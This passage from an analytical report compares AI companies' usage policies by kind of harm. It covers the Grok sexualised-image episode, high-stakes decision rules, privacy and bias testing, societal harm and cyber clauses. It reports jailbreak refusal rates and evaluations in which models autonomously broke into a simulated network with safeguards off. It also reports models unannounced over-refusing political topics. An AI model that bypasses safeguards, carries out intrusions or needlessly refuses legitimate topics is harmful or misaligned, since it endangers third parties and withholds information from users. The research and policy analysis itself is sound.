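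The Act therefore explains some of the high count for rights, since a drafter who follows it writes several clauses where one on privacy might have been enough. Five of OpenAI's 14 rights clauses and three of Anthropic's 22 follow Article 5 closely. Without them, rights would still have more clauses than any other kind of harm in OpenAI's policy, with nine, but would tie with deception in Anthropic's, with 19 each.

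Companies also choose whether to copy the Act into their policies. Google and SpaceXSI offer their models in Europe too, but neither policy mentions social scoring, emotion inference or crime prediction. Both rely on general bans on illegal use, which cover the same practices for European customers without adding to the count.

### Decisions that need a qualified person

Most rights clauses forbid something outright, but Anthropic's rules on high-stakes decisions allow AI use with conditions, since a model that helps a council get through a backlog of housing applications can do a lot of good. The rules cover three kinds of advice (legal, medical and financial) and eight kinds of decision, such as those on credit, insurance and school admissions.

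If a letting agency asks Claude to rank 60 applicants for one flat, someone with training or experience in lettings must "meaningfully review" the ranking before the agency acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The agency must also tell the applicants that it used AI. The rules on employment cover "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay" as well as hiring, so if a café chain has Claude plan next week's rota, a manager must check it. They don't apply if the model only applies a fixed formula and makes no judgment about anyone.

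Anthropic's policy doesn't define a meaningful review or set a minimum time for one, so it doesn't settle whether a recruiter who confirms 400 rejections in an hour, at nine seconds each, has done enough. Reviews are also hard for Anthropic to check, because it can see that a customer submitted a CV and asked for a rating, but not whether anyone read the answer critically. OpenAI's rule is less demanding, because it requires human review but doesn't state that the reviewer must be qualified or that the applicant must know about the AI.

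Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person concerned. The exemption covers four cases:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

A partial payment or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify for the exemption. The exemption makes sense if the review is meant to protect people from unfair refusals, because someone who gets everything she asked for has no refusal to contest. It doesn't cover credit, housing or jobs. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a favourable decision in those areas can easily hurt someone. A borrower may get a loan she can't repay, and an employer who picks one candidate turns down the others.

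Even a rule that only speeds up favourable decisions can treat people unequally. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two towns claim a benefit they are all entitled to. The model recommends full payment for 900 people in the first town and 700 in the second. Officials review the rest and correct every mistake. Everyone eventually gets the money, but three times as many people in the second town have to wait for an official. A mistaken approval can also harm the recipient if the authority notices the error a year later and wants the money back.

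European law will eventually regulate many of the same decisions. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment, education and essential services will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the July amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For those 16 months, Anthropic's European customers must by contract involve a person in such decisions, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet require this.

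### Grok and the photographs of real people

According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI, now called SpaceXSI, gave all Grok users image generation and editing tools in December 2025. People on X could take a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to "put her in a bikini", an example The Journal quotes. Grok often posted the result publicly.

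The episode is a good test of what a written rule achieves. The January 2025 edition of SpaceXSI's policy banned sexualising children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The company may have revised the policy before December, but the ban on sexualising children remained. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of that ban. The policy gave adults weaker protection, since a generated image of a colleague in a bikini is humiliating but arguably not pornographic.

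Three groups tried to measure the scale:

| Who counted | Material | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |

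AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to estimate ages. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (2026), The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, and people checked a selection. The newspaper described its total as conservative. None of the three could measure consent, so the totals may include images of invented characters and of people who uploaded their own pictures.

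The figure for children is the least certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to a central estimate of 23,000. If the sample was truly random, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The true number could be lower, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

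The failure lay less in the rule on children than in safety staffing and risk assessment. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to assess its own risks every year. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

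X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still let users digitally undress people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit material on the platform.

Regulators acted quickly at first, and several countries blocked Grok in January. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case on 12 January, and the European Commission announced another two weeks later in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Neither had reached a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content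 and was still gathering evidence. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images because British law did not cover that form of generation.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" of a plan to win users. SpaceXSI told the Associated Press that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It also said that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. In this answer, as in a usage policy, the user is the one who breaks the rule. The states want the court to examine the product's design instead.

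By August 2026, SpaceXSI had added a clause on undressing real people. It is a better rule than the old one because it specifies the act, so nobody has to argue about whether the result is pornographic.

The EU has since put a duty on the companies themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5, one on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to make such images, or if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it has no adequate safeguards. The second condition is close to what Virginia alleges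 about Grok.

The ban on intimate images would not have stopped everything that happened on X. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the regulation's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. A realistic image of a colleague in a bikini is so outside the European ban, though SpaceXSI's clause on undressing probably covers it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and would rather regulators enforced the existing rules. Her argument is strong for images of children, which were already illegal, but weaker for the separate app, because the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms while the new ban applies to the AI system wherever people use it.

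### How testers check each right

A refusal test can check whether a model declines to find a stranger's address, but not whether a model with access to private information passes it to the wrong person, which is the more common privacy problem. Some benchmarks test for this using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy means information moves in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. For instance, a diagnosis may go from a doctor to a pharmacist, but not to the patient's employer.

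Suppose Priya emails her manager that she needs a week off for surgery, and the manager asks an AI assistant to tell the team that she will be away. A good message would say that Priya is on leave without mentioning the surgery, which the team doesn't need to know about. If the assistant were writing to the company's insurer, though, leaving out the surgery might be a mistake. A tester can write many such cases, mark which facts belong in each message, and count how often the assistant includes facts that don't belong or omits facts that do. Marking the facts is difficult because reasonable people disagree about what colleagues may know.

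The manager has broken no rule, so this sort of test measures something usage policies don't cover. Refusal tests are a weak substitute, since the privacy benchmarks Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared barely agree on which models are safest.

High-stakes decisions are hard to test for a different reason. AIR-Bench treats a request to automate decisions about tenants or job applicants as harmful, but Anthropic's current policy could allow answering it. That depends on what the customer does with the answer, which the prompt doesn't show.

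A bias test looks at the decisions themselves. The tester sends a model the same loan application many times, changes only the applicant's name or stated ethnicity, and compares the results. Small gaps take a lot of applications to detect. If the tester uses separate applications for the two groups, and the model approves a proportion *p* of them, the number needed in each group to distinguish a gap *d* from chance is roughly

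*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*d*)²

Detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 applications per group when half of the applications are approved. Sending pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group reduces this number. Multiple-choice bias tests such as BBQ are much cheaper to run, but results from Desai and colleagues suggest that BBQ partly measures reasoning ability.

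None of these tests shows how a bank treats its real customers after an employee has reviewed the model's recommendations. To find that out, the bank would need to know its applicants' ethnicity or religion, information that European privacy law makes hard to collect. The July 2026 regulation partly settles this conflict between the right to equal treatment and the right to privacy. It allows companies to process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting bias, though for most companies checking for bias is optional. Companies that use the data must first show that synthetic or anonymised data won't work, and must delete the personal data once they have corrected the bias.

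Copyright is easier to test, at least in part, because a program can check a model's output for long passages copied word for word from a protected book. The program can't tell whether a close paraphrase infringes, which is a question for a court.

Outsiders can hardly test image generators for child sexual abuse material, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. A tester there who got past a model's safeguards would have committed an offence and could not publish the evidence. Public benchmarks such as AILuminate use text prompts about child exploitation, but a model's written refusals are weak evidence of what an image tool will produce. The counts of Grok's images were possible only because Grok had already posted them. The European Union's new regulation states that its ban should not prevent testers from checking whether a system complies, but this applies only where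 national law gives them a defence, so researchers in other countries face the same risk as before.

Tests for intimate images of adults don't have this problem, because an adult can consent. A tester can upload a photograph of herself and ask the tool to undress her. If the tool produces the image without checking who she is, it would presumably also produce it for a former boyfriend who uploaded the same photograph.

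## Societal harm

Societal harm is damage to an institution, or to conditions a whole population shares, that nobody can trace to identifiable victims. For example, if voters gradually stop believing official election results, the whole country is worse off, including people whose candidate won. But unlike a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam, no single voter can say what she lost and when. Only eight of the 173 clauses in the four policies are mainly about this kind of harm.

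### A million harmless letters

Suppose a transport ministry invites comments on a new motorway, and its officials have time to read 20,000 letters. A resident asks a chatbot to turn her honest objections into a clear letter. An official reads the letter in six minutes, and it slightly improves the consultation.

Now suppose a million residents do the same. Reading every letter would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 60 officials. The officials read one letter in fifty, and next time the minister doesn't bother to ask. The public, including people who never used a chatbot, has lost a way to influence decisions about roads. Nobody can show which decision would have gone differently.

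The damage depends on the total number of letters, not on what any one of them says. The ministry can read 20,000 letters, so if *n* letters arrive, none go unread up to *n* = 20,000, and *n* − 20,000 go unread above that. With any one of the million letters removed, the ministry still couldn't cope, so by the counterfactual test no single resident caused the damage.

A rule about single requests can't capture a harm that arises only when many people make the same request. A ban on using chatbots to write to ministries would forbid even the first letter, which was good citizenship. A ban on sending the 20,001st letter would be more precise, but no resident knows how many others have written. A limit on letters per user achieves nothing when each user sends one. The ministry could buy software to sort the letters, or AI companies could watch for surges, but a usage policy binds neither of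 them. Testing whether a model refuses a request has the same limitation as the rule, because it also considers one request at a time.

A lobbyist who generated a million letters and signed them with invented names would violate both OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies. The companies can forbid this because one person does it and it involves a lie.

### The eight clauses

| Provider | What the clause forbids | What it protects |
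|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Destroying or disrupting infrastructure such as power grids and water treatment | Services that a whole population needs |
| Anthropic | Breaking into critical systems, such as those for elections, healthcare or finance | The same |
| Anthropic | Interfering with military bases | National defence |
| Anthropic | Disrupting elections or other civic processes | Elections |
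| Anthropic | Suppressing turnout through deception or intimidation | Elections |
| Anthropic | Picking out content for a government to censor | Public debate |
| OpenAI | Political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and discouraging people from voting | Elections and lawmaking |
| OpenAI | National security, law enforcement or intelligence work without its approval | Limits on state power |

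Most of these clauses concern one person or organisation doing something with very large effects, such as shutting down a power grid. Such acts are much easier to prohibit than harm that builds up from many small ones. A provider without such a clause may still prohibit the act under another rule. For example, using ChatGPT to attack a water plant would break OpenAI's rule against breaching other people's systems, which is counted in the remainder.

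Anthropic's censorship clause covers work "on behalf of a government organization" but exempts ordinary content moderation. A gardening forum may therefore use Claude to remove insults, but an information ministry may not use it to list posts that criticise the president. OpenAI has no clause that mentions censorship, though its general rule against interfering with human rights might cover the ministry's use.

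OpenAI decides on national security uses case by case. Principles incorporated into its November 2026 policy rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to bypass elections, audits or legal oversight, but they don't rule out intelligence work or offensive military operations. The company expects its decisions to form something like case law, but it promises to share those precedents only internally, so outsiders may never learn what it decided. Anthropic has no general approval requirement. Its policy bans particular uses, including weapons development and battlefield management, and allows for separate contracts with governments.

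### Campaigning and deception

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the company's ban on political campaigning to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic's five clauses on democratic processes instead target lies, hidden automation, intimidation and disruption. The table applies both sets of rules to invented cases.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
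|---|---|---|
| A candidate's aide drafts a speech for her to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| A campaign sends 50,000 honest emails, adapted to each voter and labelled as AI-written | Banned | Allowed |
| A campaign sends the same emails in the names of invented neighbours | Banned | Banned |
| A campaign has a model decide which voter gets which message | Banned | No specific ban, though privacy rules apply |
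| A party runs a chatbot that answers voters' questions | Banned | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI |

OpenAI bans the adapted emails even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. It says the ban is meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company also refuses to run political adverts on its platform.

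OpenAI's clause comes closest to a rule about accumulation because it depends on scale, even when the content is true. But it mainly limits the scale of one campaign's messaging. If a million supporters each asked ChatGPT for one honest post about their candidate, each post would probably fall outside the definition. A supporter couldn't be sure, though, because OpenAI lists "posts" and "comments" among its examples and applies the restrictions to every user.

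The rule also hinders honest politics. A small party with two employees loses more from it than a large one that can pay fifty copywriters. Anthropic's rules avoid this problem, but they would let a rich campaign send every voter a truthful message about the issue most likely to move them. Models are persuasive enough to give such a campaign a real advantage, but the effect would probably fade within months, which supports limits shortly before a vote more than a year-round ban.

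OpenAI also bans lobbying, but the help page defines only campaigning. Read literally, the ban could cover the resident's letter about the motorway, although OpenAI probably meant it for professional lobbyists.

### What the policies leave out

None of the four policies has a clause on job loss, energy use, the loss of human skills, or opinion and culture becoming more uniform. Concentration of power appears only in the principles that OpenAI has incorporated. Researchers often name these harms. The last column gives the share of frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository that mention the closest matching risk, using March 2026 figures from Slattery and colleagues.

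| Omitted harm | Nearest rule in the four policies | Closest risk in the repository | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Human review of decisions about individual workers | Inequality and worse jobs | 44% |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI's principles, which cover governments | Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% |
| Energy use | None | Environmental harm | 38% |
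| Loss of skills | Bans on academic dishonesty | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% |
| Sameness of opinion and culture | Anthropic's ban on outlets that hide a common source | Devaluation of human effort | 32% |

Thirty-seven percent of the frameworks mention fraud and targeted manipulation, and about as many mention the environment. All four policies ban fraud, but none mentions the environment.

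The percentages overstate how often frameworks cover the omitted harms, because each of the repository's categories is broader than the harm next to it. A framework that covers artists' incomes but not sameness still counts towards the 32 percent. Slattery and colleagues also didn't assess how likely or severe the risks are, so the figures show which risks researchers consider, not which will do the most damage.

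Even the rules closest to the omitted harms do not cover them. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the choice if a company has Claude choose which ten call-centre workers to dismiss. That review isn't required if the company closes the whole call centre and has Claude answer the phones, because the rule exempts business operations that don't "decide about a specific individual".

The academic clauses protect honesty more than learning. If a teacher allows AI, a student can follow every rule and never learn to write an essay.

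OpenAI acknowledges that its technology can "concentrate state power", but its principles don't address private firms that use AI to dominate a market. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train other models, which may help those who already have power to keep it.

Sameness can do damage even when a chatbot improves every individual's judgment. Suppose a million voters each estimate the cost of a proposed railway. If a voter's typical error is *σ* and the correlation between any two voters' errors is *ρ*, the typical error of the average of *n* estimates is

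*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Without AI, each voter is typically wrong by £20 billion, but if their errors are independent, the average is wrong by only £20 million. If everyone then asks the same chatbot, which is wrong by £10 billion, each voter's error halves, but the error of the average becomes 500 times larger. Real voters' errors are not independent, because they read the same newspapers. With a correlation of 0.1, the average would be wrong by about £6.3 billion even without the chatbot, and the chatbot would still make it worse. Yet every question is sensible, and each answer is better than the voter's own guess.

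### Why companies leave these harms out

AI usage policies may omit job losses and energy use for commercial reasons. Many businesses buy AI to do work they would otherwise pay people for, so a clause against replacing workers would forbid much of what AI companies sell, and a limit on energy use would restrict the product.

The other explanation is that usage policies are the wrong place for such harms, because no user commits them. A shop owner who uses a chatbot instead of hiring a bookkeeper has done nothing wrong, and no rule for shop owners would settle what a country should do about bookkeepers losing work. On this view, job loss and data centres' energy use are matters for legislation, and energy use is also a matter for developers' own commitments.

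The second explanation accounts well for the form of the policies. Academic researchers have no AI sales to protect, yet three of the five test sets counted earlier contain no category that is mainly about societal harm. Companies also give up some revenue for the sake of shared institutions, as OpenAI does when it turns away political advertisers.

The harms that usage policies omit are often also missing from the places where they are supposed to belong, which weakens the case for leaving them out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly American and federal, for their coverage of each risk. Concentration of power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort were among the five risks that the fewest documents covered. The ratings are rough, and the model tended to overstate coverage, so real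 coverage may be even thinner. The 2025 transparency index found that companies' own environmental disclosures are no better.

The second explanation is also weaker for power than for energy. In the repository, Slattery and colleagues classed 35 percent of the risks about centralised power as intentional, 33 percent as unintentional and the rest as unclear. Someone who deliberately uses a model to escape an election or an audit is a user causing harm, and OpenAI's principles show that a company can write a rule against it. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI could do the same without restricting ordinary customers.

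### Studying harm that has no particular victim

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't works badly when the harm falls on everyone. Suppose chatbot use ruined a public consultation about a motorway. If researchers had randomly given a chatbot to half of the people living nearby, both halves would lose the consultation, and the trial would find no difference between them. The researchers would have to compare whole towns, or the same town before and after people there started using chatbots.

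Lists of incidents have a similar weakness, because they record events and so miss a gradual loss of skills. The summary page of the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, gives counts for five of the repository's seven domains, from 283 incidents of malicious use and misuse down to 76 involving privacy and security. Socioeconomic and environmental harm is not among the five.

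Labour data can show changes across a whole occupation. Suppose employment of translators falls by 12 percent over two years, while employment in similar office jobs that use AI less falls by 3 percent. The difference of 9 percentage points is a first estimate of AI's effect. It would be too high if translation agencies were also losing work because of a fall in trade. Translators who took the other office jobs would distort it further.

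Population surveys can track things employers don't record, such as whether people trust election results or still write their own letters. Two random samples of 1,000 people can detect a change of roughly 4 percentage points in an evenly divided opinion, but they can't show whether chatbots caused it.

A third method is to ask a model the same questions at intervals, which can show changes in the answers it gives millions of people.

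### AI Watchman

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, an audit of LLM content moderation described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the research areas of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. For these 421 topics they collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages, fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results, and translated the pages into Chinese.

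About every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and recorded whether they refused. DeepSeek's model received the pages in both languages. OpenAI's separate moderation filter checked the same pages every week. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal was more likely to be about the subject than about rude or partisan wording.

Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, or roughly 37 to 122 of the 3,121 pages. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek's model, unlike OpenAI's systems, often refused topics that are sensitive in China.

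In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who mails abortion drugs. Neither change was announced. Dai and colleagues treat both as leads for journalists and other researchers, and don't claim that the bill or the war in Gaza caused them.

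Some of the refusals had little to do with politics. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. From mid-August the researchers retried such pages in a shortened form, which should have lowered the refusal rate, so this change doesn't explain the rise for Israel. Repeating a page is also an unusual task, and a model that won't copy out an article on abortion drugs may still answer a question about them. The refusal rate also left out cases where a model altered the text without saying so, so the study could have missed these changes. The models it tested are now more than a year old, but the method would work on their successors.

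### When a refusal does the damage

Refusals on political subjects can add up to societal harm, even though a user who is refused once can look the subject up elsewhere. If one newspaper stops covering abortion, its readers can buy another. But if a large part of the public relies on the same few models, one company's policy change can remove a subject from millions of conversations at once, and most users won't know that the model would have answered a month earlier. Dai and colleagues describe this kind of moderation as a gatekeeper that can limit access to information and shape public debate.

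Governments have reasons to influence what AI companies let their models say. China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US government would buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company that wants government contracts might adjust its models' refusals for everyone. Anthropic's clause on censorship wouldn't apply if Anthropic made such a change to its own models.

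Safety benchmarks can encourage models to avoid political subjects by rewarding refusals, and their results already differ widely on which models handle political campaigning safely. OpenAI tests its models for political bias, which is a useful check on their answers, but a model that refused to discuss abortion with anyone might still look perfectly even-handed on such a test.

Answering also has risks, since a model that gives the wrong polling date could cause people to miss the vote. OpenAI has found a better option than refusing such questions. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has given American users voting information that a partner organisation compiles with election officials, along with links to official sources. This works for election dates, but whether abortion drugs should be legal has no official answer. Voters have to debate that among themselves, and a model that won't discuss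 it leaves them with less information.

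## Rules that protect something else

Of the 173 clauses in the four policies, 44 fall outside the six kinds of harm. More than half of those protect the company that wrote the policy. The table has a row for animals, but the clauses that mention them count under other kinds.

| What the clause protects (own count) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
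| The law as such | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| The provider | 8 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Animals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All remainder clauses | 20 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 44 |

### Computer systems and property

Anthropic's usage policy has a section of eight clauses on attacks against computer systems, and six of them ban only what is done without permission. A security tester may use Claude to look for weaknesses in a bank's login page only if the bank has agreed. The other two clauses ban malware and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working.

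An exemption covers security work on systems that users own or operate, on systems whose owner has agreed, and in bug bounty programmes, where a company invites outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. A volunteer who probes a hospital's website without permission breaks the policy even if she plans to report any flaws to the hospital. Anthropic's filters may block even permitted requests, so professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted filters.

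A single OpenAI clause forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach" of someone else's systems or property. It has no written exemption for security work, though a company testing its own network doesn't need one. The volunteer might not break this clause if she only looks for vulnerabilities and never exploits them. SpaceXSI lists hacking in the same line as espionage, scams and spam, with no exemption for authorised testers.

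Developers test whether models refuse hacking requests, as they do for other subjects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers also measure what the models can do, more thoroughly for hacking than for any of the six kinds of harm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* graded attacks on real software and hardware by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite".

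The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

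Hacking is unusually easy to test in this way because the target is a computer. Testers can let a model carry out the whole attack on a copy, and they don't need a judge model to decide whether the attack succeeded. Nobody can safely do the same with a nerve agent. The nearest equivalent for physical injury, the laboratory trial with novices, was slow and expensive. Most tests of privacy or distress only score text.

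This group could fit fairly easily into the six kinds, because the victim of an attack on a computer is its owner. A hacker who gets into a stranger's laptop, reads nothing and leaves has wronged the owner in the same way as the man who napped in someone else's bed. The present sorting is also a little awkward, because it counts smashing a server with a hammer under rights, where SpaceXSI's ban on destroying property sits, but leaves wiping the server with malware in the remainder. Moving all 13 clauses to rights would raise rights' average share of a policy from 30 to 36 percent.

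One reason to keep them separate is that the losses vary so much. The same ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, could cost a bakery a week's takings or stop a hospital from treating patients.

### The law as such

Anthropic's catch-all ban on breaking any other law "in your jurisdiction" encodes no particular harm, because laws prohibit acts as different as murder and, in some places, opening a shop on a Sunday. Who a breach would harm depends on which law the user broke.

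What the clause forbids also depends on the country. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a Thai student who asks Claude to sharpen an essay insulting him breaks Anthropic's policy, while a Danish student who makes the same request probably doesn't. Another clause in Anthropic's policy forbids helping a government identify content to censor, so a censor may not use Claude to find the essay, even though the policy requires the student to obey the law the censor enforces.

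DeepSeek's terms depend on the law even more heavily. They prohibit uses that violate "laws and regulations, regulatory policies", and repeat the ban on illegal use in several other places. A regulatory policy need not be a law. Klyman reports that Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power and endangering national security. DeepSeek's general ban on unlawful use could cover both without naming them, so someone who read only the terms would have little idea how much political speech they restrict.

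SpaceXSI places 27 of its 32 clauses under the heading "Comply with the law", including its ban on jailbreaks, although tricking a chatbot into swearing is generally not a crime. OpenAI's ban on "real money gambling" applies even where gambling is legal. It belongs in this group because no one has obviously wronged a gambler who knows the odds.

A general legality clause would not fit within any one of the six kinds of harm. Anyone classifying it would have to divide it among all six, in proportions that depended on the country.

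### The provider

All four companies forbid users from bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic also prohibits opening a new account to evade a ban, paying with a stolen card and reselling access to Claude. SpaceXSI's ten clauses also cover matters such as access by bots and use in unsupported regions.

A ban on jailbreaking protects other people as well as the company. If a safeguard stops people from getting bomb recipes, a rule against bypassing it protects anyone a bomb would have injured. The same safeguard may also block scams and abusive images, so the rule can't be classified under a single kind of harm.

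These bans can also hinder safety research. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaks, SpaceXSI requires written consent or membership of its official testing team, and OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it doesn't explain how that differs from unsolicited testing. A university group that sends ChatGPT 500 disguised requests for malware, to see how many it refuses, could fall under either. Klyman warns that strict enforcement of usage policies can obstruct researchers, who produce much of the public evidence on whether safeguards work.

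Rules on training other models differ widely:

| Provider | Training other models on its output |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned without authorisation, whether or not the model is a rival |
| OpenAI | Banned for models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for its own |
| Google | No clause in its usage policy |
| SpaceXSI | Banned for models that compete with it "directly or indirectly", along with any other competing product |
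| DeepSeek | Allowed, including distillation |

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. OpenAI's clause also covers people who only help with this training, for example by using ChatGPT to grade a rival model's answers or to choose its training examples.

OpenAI defends the clause on safety grounds. It argues that a capable model needs safeguards that match its risks, and that training on its output "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". Suppose a start-up collects a million of ChatGPT's answers on chemistry and trains its own model on them. The new model may learn a lot of chemistry without learning which questions to refuse, and OpenAI's filters and account bans don't apply to the people who use it.

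The danger is real, but the clause doesn't match it well. It bans a competitor with excellent safeguards, yet allows a company with none to train a model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. A rule aimed at safety would depend on the new model's safeguards. OpenAI could reply that substitutes for its general-purpose models are the most likely to be dangerous, since a program that sorts invoices can't do much damage. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why a careful competitor needs OpenAI's permission.

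Klyman found in 2024 that developers use these policies to keep competitors from using their models, and OpenAI says the November 2026 text clarifies "existing restrictions". The restrictions are therefore probably meant at least partly to protect OpenAI's market position.

The arrangement is also one-sided. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as of November 2025. The terms restrict what users may do with a model's output but let providers use both the output and the user's input for many purposes. For example, a provider may use a novelist's chats to train its next model unless she opts out, but she may not use the replies to train a competing model. Users are also solely responsible for whether the output meets the provider's standards, although they have no control over how the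 model works.

Some of these clauses would fit under rights. Paying with a stolen card, for example, takes property from the card's owner or from the provider. The bans on competition do not fit any of the categories, because a provider that loses customers to a better product has not been wronged.

### Animals

SpaceXSI forbids "engaging in animal cruelty". Anthropic mentions animals in two bans, one on facilitating or promoting violence against them and one on glorifying cruelty to them. Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions animals, so a user who asked ChatGPT how to train dogs to fight would break only OpenAI's general rule on illicit activities.

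The two companies' rules differ in scope. Someone who has a chatbot write an advert for a cockfight is promoting violence against animals, which Anthropic bans, but may not be "engaging in" cruelty, as the other company's rule puts it. Anthropic's clause also refers to "any act of violence", which, read literally, could include hunting deer or slaughtering a pig. Neither policy defines cruelty or mentions farming, which kills far more animals than fights do.

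These rules fit easily under physical injury, since people can wound animals. SpaceXSI's clause and Anthropic's clause on violence are already counted there, while Anthropic's clause on glorifying cruelty is counted under offence. If the six kinds covered only harm to people, SpaceXSI's clause would move to the remainder, but Anthropic's two would stay where they are because both also deal with violence against people.

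### AI models

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". No other provider in the comparison has such a rule. It is also unusual because it applies to what the user writes, regardless of how the model replies.

Anthropic's rule against abusing AI models covers only abuse that is both sustained and needless. A programmer who swears at Claude for deleting a file is abusive only briefly, so the rule does not apply to him. It is meant for users such as someone who tells Claude every evening that he is about to erase it, just to read its pleas. The rule excludes ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

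Anthropic's rule against pointless cruelty to models is a precaution. The company has researched "model welfare" since 2025 and is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, but it regards Claude's moral status as uncertain. If there is even a small chance that a model can suffer, the rule might prevent some suffering, and it barely affects other users.

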